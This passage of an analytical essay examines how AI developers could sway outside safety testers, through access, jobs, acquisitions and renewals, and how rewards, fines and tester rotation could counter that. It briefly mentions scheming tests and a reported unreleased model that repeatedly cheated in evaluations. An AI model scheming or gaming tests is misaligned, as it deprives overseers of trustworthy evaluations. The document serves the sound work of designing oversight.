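The developer controls almost every part of a tester's access. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance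 contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

A developer could also reward a tester by promising deeper access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Testers at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations, those at the middle level receive more information, and those at the highest, currently METR, have access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

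This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner. But Anthropic will know SecureBio's conclusions when it decides, so a tester in that position might expect a mild review to help its case. OpenAI has a similar choice, because it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. If a developer promotes a tester, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is rewarding good work or a friendly report.

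### Jobs

A job offer benefits one person, whereas the regulator's reward goes to the organisation. If the employee who holds the hospital-network transcripts earns a fixed salary, the $20 million reward may not make a job offer any less tempting. The organisation would have to share the reward with its staff or make sure that several people see each finding.

Suppose the employee earns $400,000 a year and the developer offers $1 million for a post it doesn't need. The employee gains $600,000, or 60 cents for each dollar the developer spends. If the employee does work worth $900,000 to the developer, the favour costs the developer $100,000, and the employee gains $6 for each dollar of that cost. The developer will often have a use for such people, because the skills needed to test a model are scarce. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is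 METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Journalists have reported moves in the other direction, from developers to testers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, whose staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks between the two companies, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

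Someone who moves from a developer to a tester may still have friends at the developer, and perhaps shares in it, though the move can't be a reward for a report they wrote as a tester.

### Shares and takeovers

A developer can also invest in a tester or buy it. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

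A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire or making some other commercial arrangement. The two sides did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Mowshowitz also relays the story, but these accounts all trace back to The Information, so they don't independently confirm it.

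The reported price was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February 2026, so its owners stood to gain about $3.75 billion on paper. If OpenAI expected the technology to be worth $5 billion to it, the purchase would have given them that gain at no net cost to OpenAI, which few other favours could do.

The talks began before Goodfire started its assessment, so the offer was not a reward for its findings. A tester that turns down one offer may still hope for a better one, though in Goodfire's case the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire would depend less on OpenAI if it sold to several developers, but it would still want to keep each of them as a customer.

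Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to IT之家. It therefore has a small financial interest in a company that now inspects its main competitor. Developers cannot invest in non-profit testers such as METR and Transluce, which have no shares to sell.

### Shared funders and social ties

Some critics of METR argue that its donors profit when Anthropic does. In a widely read post on X, the writer Kevin Bass (2026) claims that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures Foundation, that the shares are now worth more than $7 billion, and that this money supports the organisations that fund METR. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

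Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claims without verifying them and includes some replies. Moskovitz said the Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, said his organisation had not received the shares. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

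METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This answers the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but it doesn't settle whether some of METR's donors own part of Anthropic.

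At least one does have such a link. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, was the source of a $548,000 grant to METR in 2025, including matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. In August 2026, METR said it had raised $71 million in six months, and the grant is less than 1% of that amount.

The incentive from a shared funder is also usually weak unless a finding threatens the whole company. Protos reports that Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. If a finding reduced Anthropic's value by $100 million, the foundation would lose at most $0.8 million. A foundation that gave away 5% of its assets each year would have up to $40,000 less per year to divide among all its grantees. But if a finding halved Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, the foundation could lose nearly $4 billion, and its grants could fall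 by about $190 million a year. Anthropic doesn't need to do anything for this incentive to exist, and it can't direct the grants to reward a particular report.

Friendships with a developer's staff also make a tester more sympathetic to the developer, without any payment. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Such ties arise easily in a small field, and METR disclosed its own voluntarily.

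### Joint research and reputation

Developers can raise a tester's standing by working with it or praising it. OpenAI and Apollo Research jointly developed tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and published the work in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). About a year later, OpenAI chose Apollo as an assessor. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example, which gave METR worldwide publicity at no expense to Anthropic.

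A developer can easily make this kind of benefit depend on a tester's findings by choosing whom to invite to the next project. But it may also prefer partners whose independence readers trust, because praise from a tester with a reputation for leniency is worth less.

METR has at times turned down status it could have claimed. In its earlier post, it objected to being called an auditor and said nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It pointed out that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies and lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

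### Ranking the channels

In the theory, k is at most 1, because disguising a payment wastes some of it. Free tokens and job offers show that k can be higher when a favour costs the developer little. The same applies to future contracts. The $5 million contract in the hospital-network case has a k of 0.4 if the developer commissions the work as a favour. If the developer has to hire a tester anyway, choosing this one costs nothing extra and gives the tester $2 million.

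The ranking below is an estimate, from the most efficient channel to the least.

| Channel | Value to the tester of each dollar spent | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Access, joint research and praise | Often more than $1 | The tester can use only so much |
| Compute credits | More than $1 at first, then much less | The amount the tester would have bought |
| Shares or a takeover | About $1, or more if the developer wants the company | Non-profits have no shares to sell |
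| A higher fee for the same work | About $1 | The increase appears in the contract |
| Jobs | About 60 cents, or more if the developer needs the person | Only individuals benefit |
| Future contracts and other business | About 40 cents, or more if the developer must hire someone anyway | Most of the money pays for work |
| Shared funders | Close to zero | The developer doesn't control the grants |

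A developer can make every benefit except the last depend on the findings by waiting to see them before deciding whether to grant it. A higher fee is the easiest to detect, because a regulator that has the contract can compare the price with the work. Access is harder to police, because a developer can nearly always give a security reason for refusing it.

The most efficient favours are often small, so a single value of k can mislead the regulator. Let C be what these cheap favours cost the developer and W what they are worth to the tester. The developer would use them first and spend the rest of the stake on less efficient ones, so the reward has to satisfy

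s ≥ W + k(V − C).

Suppose the developer can offer deeper access and spare computing credits that cost it $1.2 million and are worth $2 million to the tester. Each dollar it spends on other favours is worth 20 cents to the tester. For the hospital-network transcripts, with a stake of $100 million, the reward needed to outbid the developer rises from $20 million to about $21.8 million. For the flawed feature worth $30 million to the developer, it rises from $6 million to about $7.8 million, an increase of nearly 30%. Cheap favours therefore make the largest proportional difference for minor findings, and a regulator that looks only at large payments will set those rewards too low.

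### What testers gain from finding danger

Testers can also benefit from reporting alarming findings. METR is best known for finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and it has also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated in tests. Findings like these attract attention, and donors who worry about AI have more reason to support a tester that shows their worry is justified. Commercial testers have a similar incentive, since a company such as Goodfire, which sells tools for finding hidden faults in models, can advertise the faults it finds.

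Bass also claims that funders of METR pay for alarming journalism about AI, and that this journalism increases demand for METR's work. In the same argument, he says METR can't risk harming Anthropic. The two pressures are compatible, because a tester under both would describe AI as dangerous in general and Anthropic as careful. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that METR has exaggerated, and its findings could be alarming because the models are.

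Let g be what the tester gains in donations and reputation when it reports a danger. The tester then receives s + g for reporting the evidence, so the regulator can reduce the reward s by g. If reporting the hospital-network transcripts would bring the tester $3 million in new donations, a reward of $17 million is enough to match the developer's favours.

The same gain makes forgery more attractive. In the earlier example, where an appeal exposes 90% of forged findings, a penalty of $2.2 million was enough to deter forgery. That penalty still works if donors withdraw their money after a successful appeal, but it has to rise to about $5.2 million if the tester keeps the $3 million. The regulator can avoid most of this increase by having a second team check the finding before the tester publishes it, so that forgeries rarely attract donations.

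## Checking whether the reward is affordable when a release is worth billions

The hospital-network case put $100 million at stake, but the largest developers now take in more than that in a day. If a finding delays one of their main releases by a month, V can approach $1 billion, and the formula gives a reward larger than most testers' budgets.

### Estimating the stake from the delay

V should include only what a delay costs the developer, because a developer that has to postpone a model keeps the rest of its business. OpenAI's latest funding round valued the whole company at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Using that figure for V, with k at 0.2, would overstate the reward at $250 billion.

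Most of that cost is lost revenue. According to the same report, OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, or about $4.17 billion a month. If 20% of that revenue depends on the new model, a month's delay costs about $833 million. With k = 0.2, the reward is about $167 million.

The size of the reward depends on how revenue is counted. In September, OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion, then later told them it was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to an attempt to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. A regulator that had used the first figure would have set the reward at $233 million.

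Annualised revenue also projects recent sales over a whole year, so it can exceed what a growing company has earned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, which would make the reward $133 million. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the same quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and the same assumptions would make the reward about $226 million.

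The 20% is an assumption, but OpenAI's recent sales suggest it is reasonable. November's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The comparison is imperfect because the model was disappointing rather than delayed, and the outlook may have been too optimistic.

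A developer also saves some costs during a delay, so its loss depends on how far its costs fall when its sales do. A company that loses money overall can still lose more by postponing a release, and this applies to OpenAI, which made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed while most of its revenue depends on usage, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes, so a delay would save it little. If a developer could recover 40% of the lost revenue by using the idle computers for something else, V would fall to $500 million and the reward to $100 million.

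### Adding competition and fundraising

Some customers may move to a rival during the delay and stay there. If OpenAI lost 2% of its revenue this way for six months, V would rise by $500 million. A model's quality relative to its rivals seems to affect sales. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors'.

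OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, on the day its rival Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. So a developer with a lot at stake won't always hide bad news. The reports don't establish that the cancellation caused OpenAI's slower sales in the following months.

A delay can also make it more expensive to raise money. If a developer is selling $20 billion of new shares and the delay lowers the price by 1%, its existing owners lose about $200 million. The regulator should not add the whole fall in the company's market value to V, because much of that fall reflects lost revenue that V already includes.

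Adding $500 million for competition and $200 million for fundraising brings V to about $1.5 billion and the reward to about $307 million. The timing of a share sale can matter even more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). A 1% lower price would have cost it about $813 million, nearly as much as the revenue OpenAI would lose from a month's delay. But investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion in the weeks before the listing, so a regulator would have struggled to isolate the effect of a single finding.

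### How the reward compares with testers' budgets

The table counts only lost revenue, at $833 million a month.

| Delay | Stake (V) | Reward if k is 0.05 | Reward if k is 0.2 | Reward if k is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $192 million | $10 million | $38 million | $77 million |
| One month | $833 million | $42 million | $167 million | $333 million |
| Three months | $2.5 billion | $125 million | $500 million | $1 billion |

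METR has $71 million in commitments, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator with about 30 employees, announced a $40 million funding round in August. If k is 0.2, the reward exceeds METR's $71 million once the delay passes 13 days.

This comparison doesn't show that the reward is unaffordable, because the regulator pays it to the tester. The tester's budget matters when the regulator wants to charge an entry fee or impose a penalty.

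The formula may also overstate how much a developer can secretly give a small tester. To make silence worth $167 million to METR, a developer would have to secretly give it a benefit worth 12 times the contributions it received in 2024. If the largest favour the developer could hide were worth $10 million to the tester, a $10 million reward would be enough, however much the release was worth.

That limit is less reliable for commercial testers. A developer can buy a company openly for billions, as OpenAI considered doing with Goodfire, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the price includes a reward for silence. A regulator could therefore offer a much smaller reward to a non-profit whose accounts it can inspect than it would need to offer a start-up open to a takeover.

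### What the regulator would actually spend

Even without such a limit, if the tester has a 5% chance of finding proof, a reward of $167 million costs an average of about $8.3 million per inspection, or $83 million a year for ten major releases. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, so a levy of less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at that rate would cover it.

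The reward is also a transfer from taxpayers or developers to the tester, so its cost to society is mainly the cost of collecting the money. If raising each dollar in tax does 30 cents of damage to the economy, ten inspections a year cost society about $25 million.

In theory, the regulator can also recover the reward. If each inspection costs the tester $2 million and the chance of a reward is worth $8.3 million, the tester would forgo a flat fee and pay the regulator $6.3 million for the right to inspect. It would then break even on average.

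A real tester could run out of money before it earned a reward. Each inspection that found nothing would cost it $8.3 million, including its expenses, so $71 million would cover eight inspections. There is a 66% chance that none of the eight would produce proof. A tester that earned a reward could pay for the next 20 inspections, but few donors would want to fund a tester at that risk. Limited liability also prevents the regulator from collecting money the tester doesn't have.

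Public budgets create a similar problem for the regulator. With ten inspections a year, it would owe no rewards in 60% of years and two or more in about 9%. An agency that has to return unspent money each year can't save for the expensive years. If the law let it keep a fund and top it up to $333 million every year, the fund would cover all the rewards in about 99 years out of 100.

A larger reward also makes fabricating findings more tempting. If appeals expose 90% of forgeries, a reward of $167 million requires a penalty of about $18.5 million to deter forgery, which is more than METR received in 2024.

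### High wages instead of rewards

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), written before Tirole's model, Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed keeping enforcers honest by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing any who took bribes. A dishonest enforcer would then risk losing years of extra pay. To stop the job from becoming a windfall, each recruit would pay an entrance fee, receive roughly the interest on it as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension after an honest career.

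For an AI tester, the cost of this scheme depends on how often hidden evidence comes to light. Suppose that happens 10% of the time and the regulator imposes no fines. Hiding the evidence is then worth $750 million to the developer on average, enough to buy favours worth $150 million to the tester. Since the tester would be caught only one time in ten, it will refuse the favours only if it stands to lose ten times their value, or $1.5 billion, in future pay. At an interest rate of 10%, this requires extra pay of $150 million a year, nearly twice what the regulator would expect to spend on rewards.

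If half of all hidden evidence came to light, extra pay of about $17 million a year would be enough. Like a flat fee, high pay gives the tester no reason to invent a danger. But no AI tester could pay an entrance fee as large as Becker and Stigler's scheme would require, so the regulator would have to bear most of the cost.

Becker and Stigler also considered letting private enforcers keep the fines from the cases they win, which is closer to Tirole's reward.

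### What the securities whistleblower programme shows

The United States already pays large sums for evidence of securities fraud. Under a programme that Congress created in 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases that result in sanctions of more than $1 million. In 2023, it awarded nearly $279 million to one person, so a reward of $167 million would have a precedent. The awards come from a fund that the SEC replenishes with penalties, so they do not depend on annual budgets.

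An AI regulator could copy this by fining the developer of a dangerous model and giving the tester a share. But the developer would also pay to avoid the fine, so the fine adds to the stake. Let F be the fine and a the tester's share of it. The tester reports if aF ≥ k(V + F), which means that

F ≥ kV/(a − k).

If the tester's share of the fine is 30%, k is 0.2 and V is $833 million, the fine has to be about $1.67 billion, of which the tester receives $500 million. If k is 0.3 or more, no fine is large enough, because each extra dollar of fine raises the value of the developer's favours by at least as much as it raises the tester's award.

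A percentage award also requires a punishable offence, so it would work better for findings about the developer's conduct, such as a skipped safeguard test, than for findings about what the model can do.

The SEC's rules generally exclude auditors from whistleblower awards for violations they learn of through their work, with some exceptions. In AI testing, awards for individuals might be most useful as a check on the testers. If a tester's employees could earn an award for exposing a side contract, hidden evidence would be more likely to come out.

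### Replacing part of the reward

A fine for hiding evidence does not raise the stake in the same way, because a developer that lets the tester report never pays it. With a 10% chance of detection, a $7.5 billion fine on the developer would remove the need for a reward. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, so it could pay such a fine. But it has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

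The law may not allow a fine that large. The European Union's AI Act generally caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. With a fine of that size, the required reward falls to $120 million if the chance of detection is 10%, to $50 million if it is 25%, and to zero if it is about 36%. Better detection can therefore save the regulator a lot of money where the law limits fines.

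Releasing a model in stages can reduce V, but it may cost more than it saves. Suppose the developer releases the model to a quarter of its customers each month, and a finding delays only the next group, which then gets the model a month later along with the following group. Delaying one group by a month costs the developer $208 million, so a reward of $42 million is enough and the regulator saves about $6.3 million per inspection. But even if the model is safe, the schedule makes customers wait six weeks on average, which costs the developer $1.25 billion per release. The savings on rewards are too small to justify this cost, but learning how the model behaves in real use might justify it.

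The regulator can avoid that cost by responding more narrowly to a finding. If a model could write attack code, the regulator might withhold only its programming tools, and only from unapproved customers. If those tools brought in a tenth of the new revenue, V would be $83 million and the reward about $17 million. Developers of safe models would lose nothing. The narrower response works only if the developer can separate the dangerous feature from the rest of the model, since customers might otherwise get the same code through the ordinary chat service.

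Lowering k saves as much as staging the release, without the delay. If restrictions on favours cut k from 0.2 to 0.05, the reward for a month's delay would fall from $167 million to $42 million. Using several independent testers with the same evidence would also help, because the developer would have to pay each one to stay silent.

The regulator can combine these measures. With k at 0.05 and only the programming tools at stake, the reward is about $4 million. It rises to about $6 million if the developer can still offer deeper access and spare computing credits worth $2 million to the tester, which is about three times the flat fee in the hospital-network case.

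## Breaking collusion that rests on repeated dealings

The calculations so far assume that a developer will deliver any favour it promises, but no court would enforce the promise. A tester that hid the hospital-network transcripts in exchange for next year's contract could not sue if the developer then hired another tester. The developer could not sue either if the tester accepted a favour and reported the transcripts anyway.

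According to the teaching notes *Lecture on Contract Theory*, Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992) divides the literature by how it treats the enforcement of side contracts. Some economists assume that side contracts are enforceable and work out how the principal should respond. Others ask why colluders keep their word, and the notes list honour, revenge and reputation as possible reasons. A regulator can do little about a tester's sense of honour, but it can influence how often the same tester and developer work together and who decides whether they do so again.

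### When both sides keep their word

Suppose the tester makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer that renews its contract after every clean report and would drop it after a damaging one. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar expected in a year's time. If δ is 0.9, next year's profit is worth $1.8 million today, the following year's $1.62 million, and so on, which adds up to $18 million. Let b be the yearly benefit to the tester. It keeps quiet if the future benefits are worth more than the reward for reporting:

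δb/(1−δ) > s.

The $20 million reward is therefore worth slightly more than the renewals. If δ were 0.95, the renewals would be worth $38 million. If δ were 0.9 but the tester saw a one-in-five chance each year that the work would end for an unrelated reason, δ would in effect fall to 0.72 and the renewals would be worth only about $5 million.

The developer must also prefer granting the favours to ending the relationship. Let m be the yearly cost of the favours and p the chance that an inspection produces proof of danger, which is 5% in the example. A developer that breaks its promise saves m now, but from then on testers report whatever they find. If it keeps its promise, it gains pV − m in an average year. It therefore keeps its promise if

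m ≤ δ(pV − m)/(1−δ), which simplifies to m ≤ δpV.

With a stake of $100 million, the limit is $4.5 million a year, so a developer's promise to commission a $5 million contract purely as a favour isn't believable. But a developer that has to hire a tester anyway pays nothing extra to keep the same one, so the tester can count on renewal.

The same reasoning limits one-off favours. If the developer promises to spend $X million on a favour each time the tester hides proof, breaking the promise saves $X million now but loses an average of 5% of $(100 − X) million in each later year. Those later losses have a present value of nine times the yearly amount, so the developer keeps its promise only if X is at most about 31. At a transfer efficiency of 0.2, a $31 million favour is worth $6.2 million to the tester, far less than the $20 million it could receive if courts enforced side contracts. Adding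 the $18 million in renewals brings the total to about $24 million, which exceeds the reward.

### Favours that the next tester can see

A side contract can be self-enforcing even if the tester deals with the developer only once. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model a firm that needs permission to sell a product and faces a new expert from the regulator each time. The expert, who sometimes finds evidence that the product is unsafe, files a report and then looks for a job. Secret bribes fail in this model because the next expert can't see whether the firm paid the last one, so the firm has no reason to pay. A well-paid job works because later experts can see it and conclude that the firm rewards leniency.

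In one of the paper's graphed examples, permission is worth 20 to the firm, and 10% of the time the expert finds evidence that it could hide. By the paper's formula, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 can credibly offer lenient experts a salary up to 2.8 above what they could earn elsewhere. A firm that is less patient, or that needs permission less often, can credibly promise less.

In AI testing, announcements of new contracts and deeper access let every tester see whom a developer favours. Secret favours could also work better than in the model, because a testing organisation lasts for years and knows whether the developer kept its earlier promises. Replacing a tester therefore removes the secret favours that depend on a shared history, but the new tester may still have noticed what happened to its predecessor.

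### How the temptation grows

Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, traces capture to repeated dealings between an interest group and a regulatory agency. He also partly explains why side payments are costly, which earlier models assumed. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, he set out to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. In his model, the principal commits to a sequence of output levels for the regulated firm that move further from the efficient level as the years pass.

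A similar decline could happen in the AI example if working together made the two sides more confident that their relationship would last. If this confidence raised δ from 0.9 to 0.95, the largest one-off favour the developer could credibly promise would rise from $31 million to about $49 million, on top of the increase in the value of renewals.

Auditors of company accounts also come to have more to lose. In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor learns about a client in the first year and can then do the work more cheaply than a newcomer. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that competing auditors anticipate the later profits and bid less than the first year's work costs them, a practice called low-balling. If the tester in the example expected $2 million a year from the second year onwards, competition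 could push its first-year price as much as $18 million below cost. The tester has already taken that loss by the time it finds the transcripts, so the loss gives it no reason to hide them. It has a reason to hide them because the developer can still take away the later profits.

DeAngelo also saw a protection in this, because an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose all the others, so its future profits from them act as a bond. Suppose a tester has five clients, each worth $18 million in future profit, and a 25% chance of being caught if it hides evidence for one of them. Its expected loss from the other four is $18 million, as much as it gains by keeping the one. With only one other client, the expected loss is $4.5 million. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats fee income spread across many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. But AI testers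 have few large developers to spread their work across.

The evidence on this is mixed. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors to have a significant learning curve. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) finds that auditors report more conservatively for larger clients and attributes this to the auditors' concern for their own reputation. If fear of losing a valuable client were the stronger motive, they should have been more lenient with these clients.

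### An experiment with changing partners

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested whether separating the two sides reduces bribery. Participants in Bonn, mostly students, played firms or officials for 30 rounds, with neutral instructions that did not mention bribery. In each round, a firm could send an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times whatever she accepted. She then chose between two options. One gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

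In an earlier experiment with the same rules, 18 pairs stayed together throughout. Abbink ran three new sessions of 18 people each, who changed partners at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Changing partners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

With staff rotation, firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) used a different design and found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

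Rotation reduced bribery without ending it, even though the players were anonymous. Abbink had divided them into undisclosed groups of three firms and three officials, so they met the same partner about every third round but could not know it. AI testers and developers, by contrast, know whom they are dealing with. The experiment also left out the cost of training new officials, the aspect of rotation that audit researchers have disputed most.

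### What happens when companies change auditors

Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm since the 1980s. Until 2006, an auditor served a three-year term that the company could renew twice. If the prospect of renewal makes auditors lenient, they should be stricter in the third term, when they can no longer be renewed. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, tested this on 171 companies from 1985 to 2004. They measured how far each company's working capital exceeded the level its sales would predict, since an unexplained excess can be a sign of flattering accounts. This measure was lower in the third term than in the first, by an average of 1.2% of sales, after adjusting for differences such as company size and debt.

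In a plain comparison of averages, the prospect of renewal explains the results slightly better than auditors' growing experience does. The measure hardly changed between the first and second terms, when auditors were gaining experience and renewal was still possible. It fell between the second and third, but the difference was only marginally significant and appeared only among companies with a positive excess. The study also assumes that more cautious accounts are better.

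Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, judge the same Italian system less favourably. New auditors charged 16% less than normal although they worked 17% more hours, but their later fees more than made up for the discount. This resembles the low first-year pricing DeAngelo described. Outgoing auditors worked as hard as before but charged 7% more in their final year. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

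Many countries instead let the audit firm stay but require a change of the partner in charge of the audit. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) finds that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The sample contained 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon see the files has a reason to fix any problems in them.

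The American evidence offers less support for rotation. CPA Practice Advisor reported that Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, using data on 2,385 compulsory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and they found little evidence that a new partner's fresh look helped. The firms took costly steps to smooth the change, including having the next partner shadow the current one.

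The benefits of rotation may depend on the market. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 Chinese companies and found the clearest improvement in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing auditors. The lack of legal rules in AI testing therefore favours rotation, but the small number of testers counts against it.

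Rotation also works poorly if the parties expect to meet again soon. Chinese audit partners must step down after five years, but *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* finds that a considerable number left voluntarily after four and returned a year later. These partners were less likely to criticise the accounts just before they left and in the two years after they returned, even though the quality of the accounts had declined.

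### Declining to renew a tester's access

AI testing has several features that make collusion self-enforcing. A few developers deal with a few testers, and they can expect to meet again at each major release. The pilots at OpenAI last only weeks or months. When such an arrangement ends, a developer that dislikes a tester's findings can drop the tester by not renewing, without accusing it of poor work or breaking a contract.

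A non-profit that charges no fee may care about losing access as much as a company cares about losing profit. In a 1997 model by Acemoglu and Gietzmann, as summarised by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, an auditor takes less care and does not report the errors it finds if the client can credibly threaten to dismiss it.

But carrying out the threat would hurt the developer too. If it dropped a respected tester straight after a critical report, customers and journalists would suspect retaliation, and it would have few equally trusted testers to hire instead. A small or little-known tester has less protection. Developers have the power to end the relationship, but that is not evidence that any has used that power to pressure a tester.

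### Choosing terms that remove the threat

Longer contracts help less than one might expect if the developer still decides on renewal. Under a three-year contract, a tester that reports evidence in the first year keeps its profit for the next two years but loses all later profit, which is worth $14.6 million today. In the third year, it again has $18 million to lose. The developer loses this leverage only when the tester's future profit no longer depends on the developer's decision.

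| Arrangement | Future profit the developer can take away | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal every year | $18 million | The tester always has a renewal to protect |
| Three-year terms, renewable without limit | $14.6 million to $18 million | The temptation is strongest just before renewal |
| Three-year terms with a nine-year limit, as in Italy | $8.4 million at the end of the first term, $4.9 million at the end of the second, none in the third | Protection comes late |
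| One fixed term that the developer cannot cut short | None | A new tester has to learn the developer's systems |
| Random assignment for each release | None | Several testers have to learn them |
| Access guaranteed by the regulator | None | A poor tester is hard to remove |

How often to change testers depends on how much a newcomer misses. Suppose again that nine testers in ten are honest, that the rest hide what they find, and that each proof would prevent $500 million of harm. Collusion then costs the public an average of $2.5 million per inspection. If a new tester finds 40% of dangerous models in its first year instead of 50%, that costs $5 million that year. With one inspection a year, changing testers every two years therefore costs as much as the collusion it prevents. If newcomers did worse for three years, as in the 2015 Italian study, the break-even term would be six years.

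The regulator can reduce the loss by having the old and new testers work together for a few weeks. The new tester could also rerun some of its predecessor's tests, which would make hidden evidence more likely to surface. In a 2011 document that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta quote, the American audit regulator raised the case of Enron, the energy company whose fraud destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. It suggested that the two companies would have had a very different relationship if Andersen had known a rival would take over the audit the following year.

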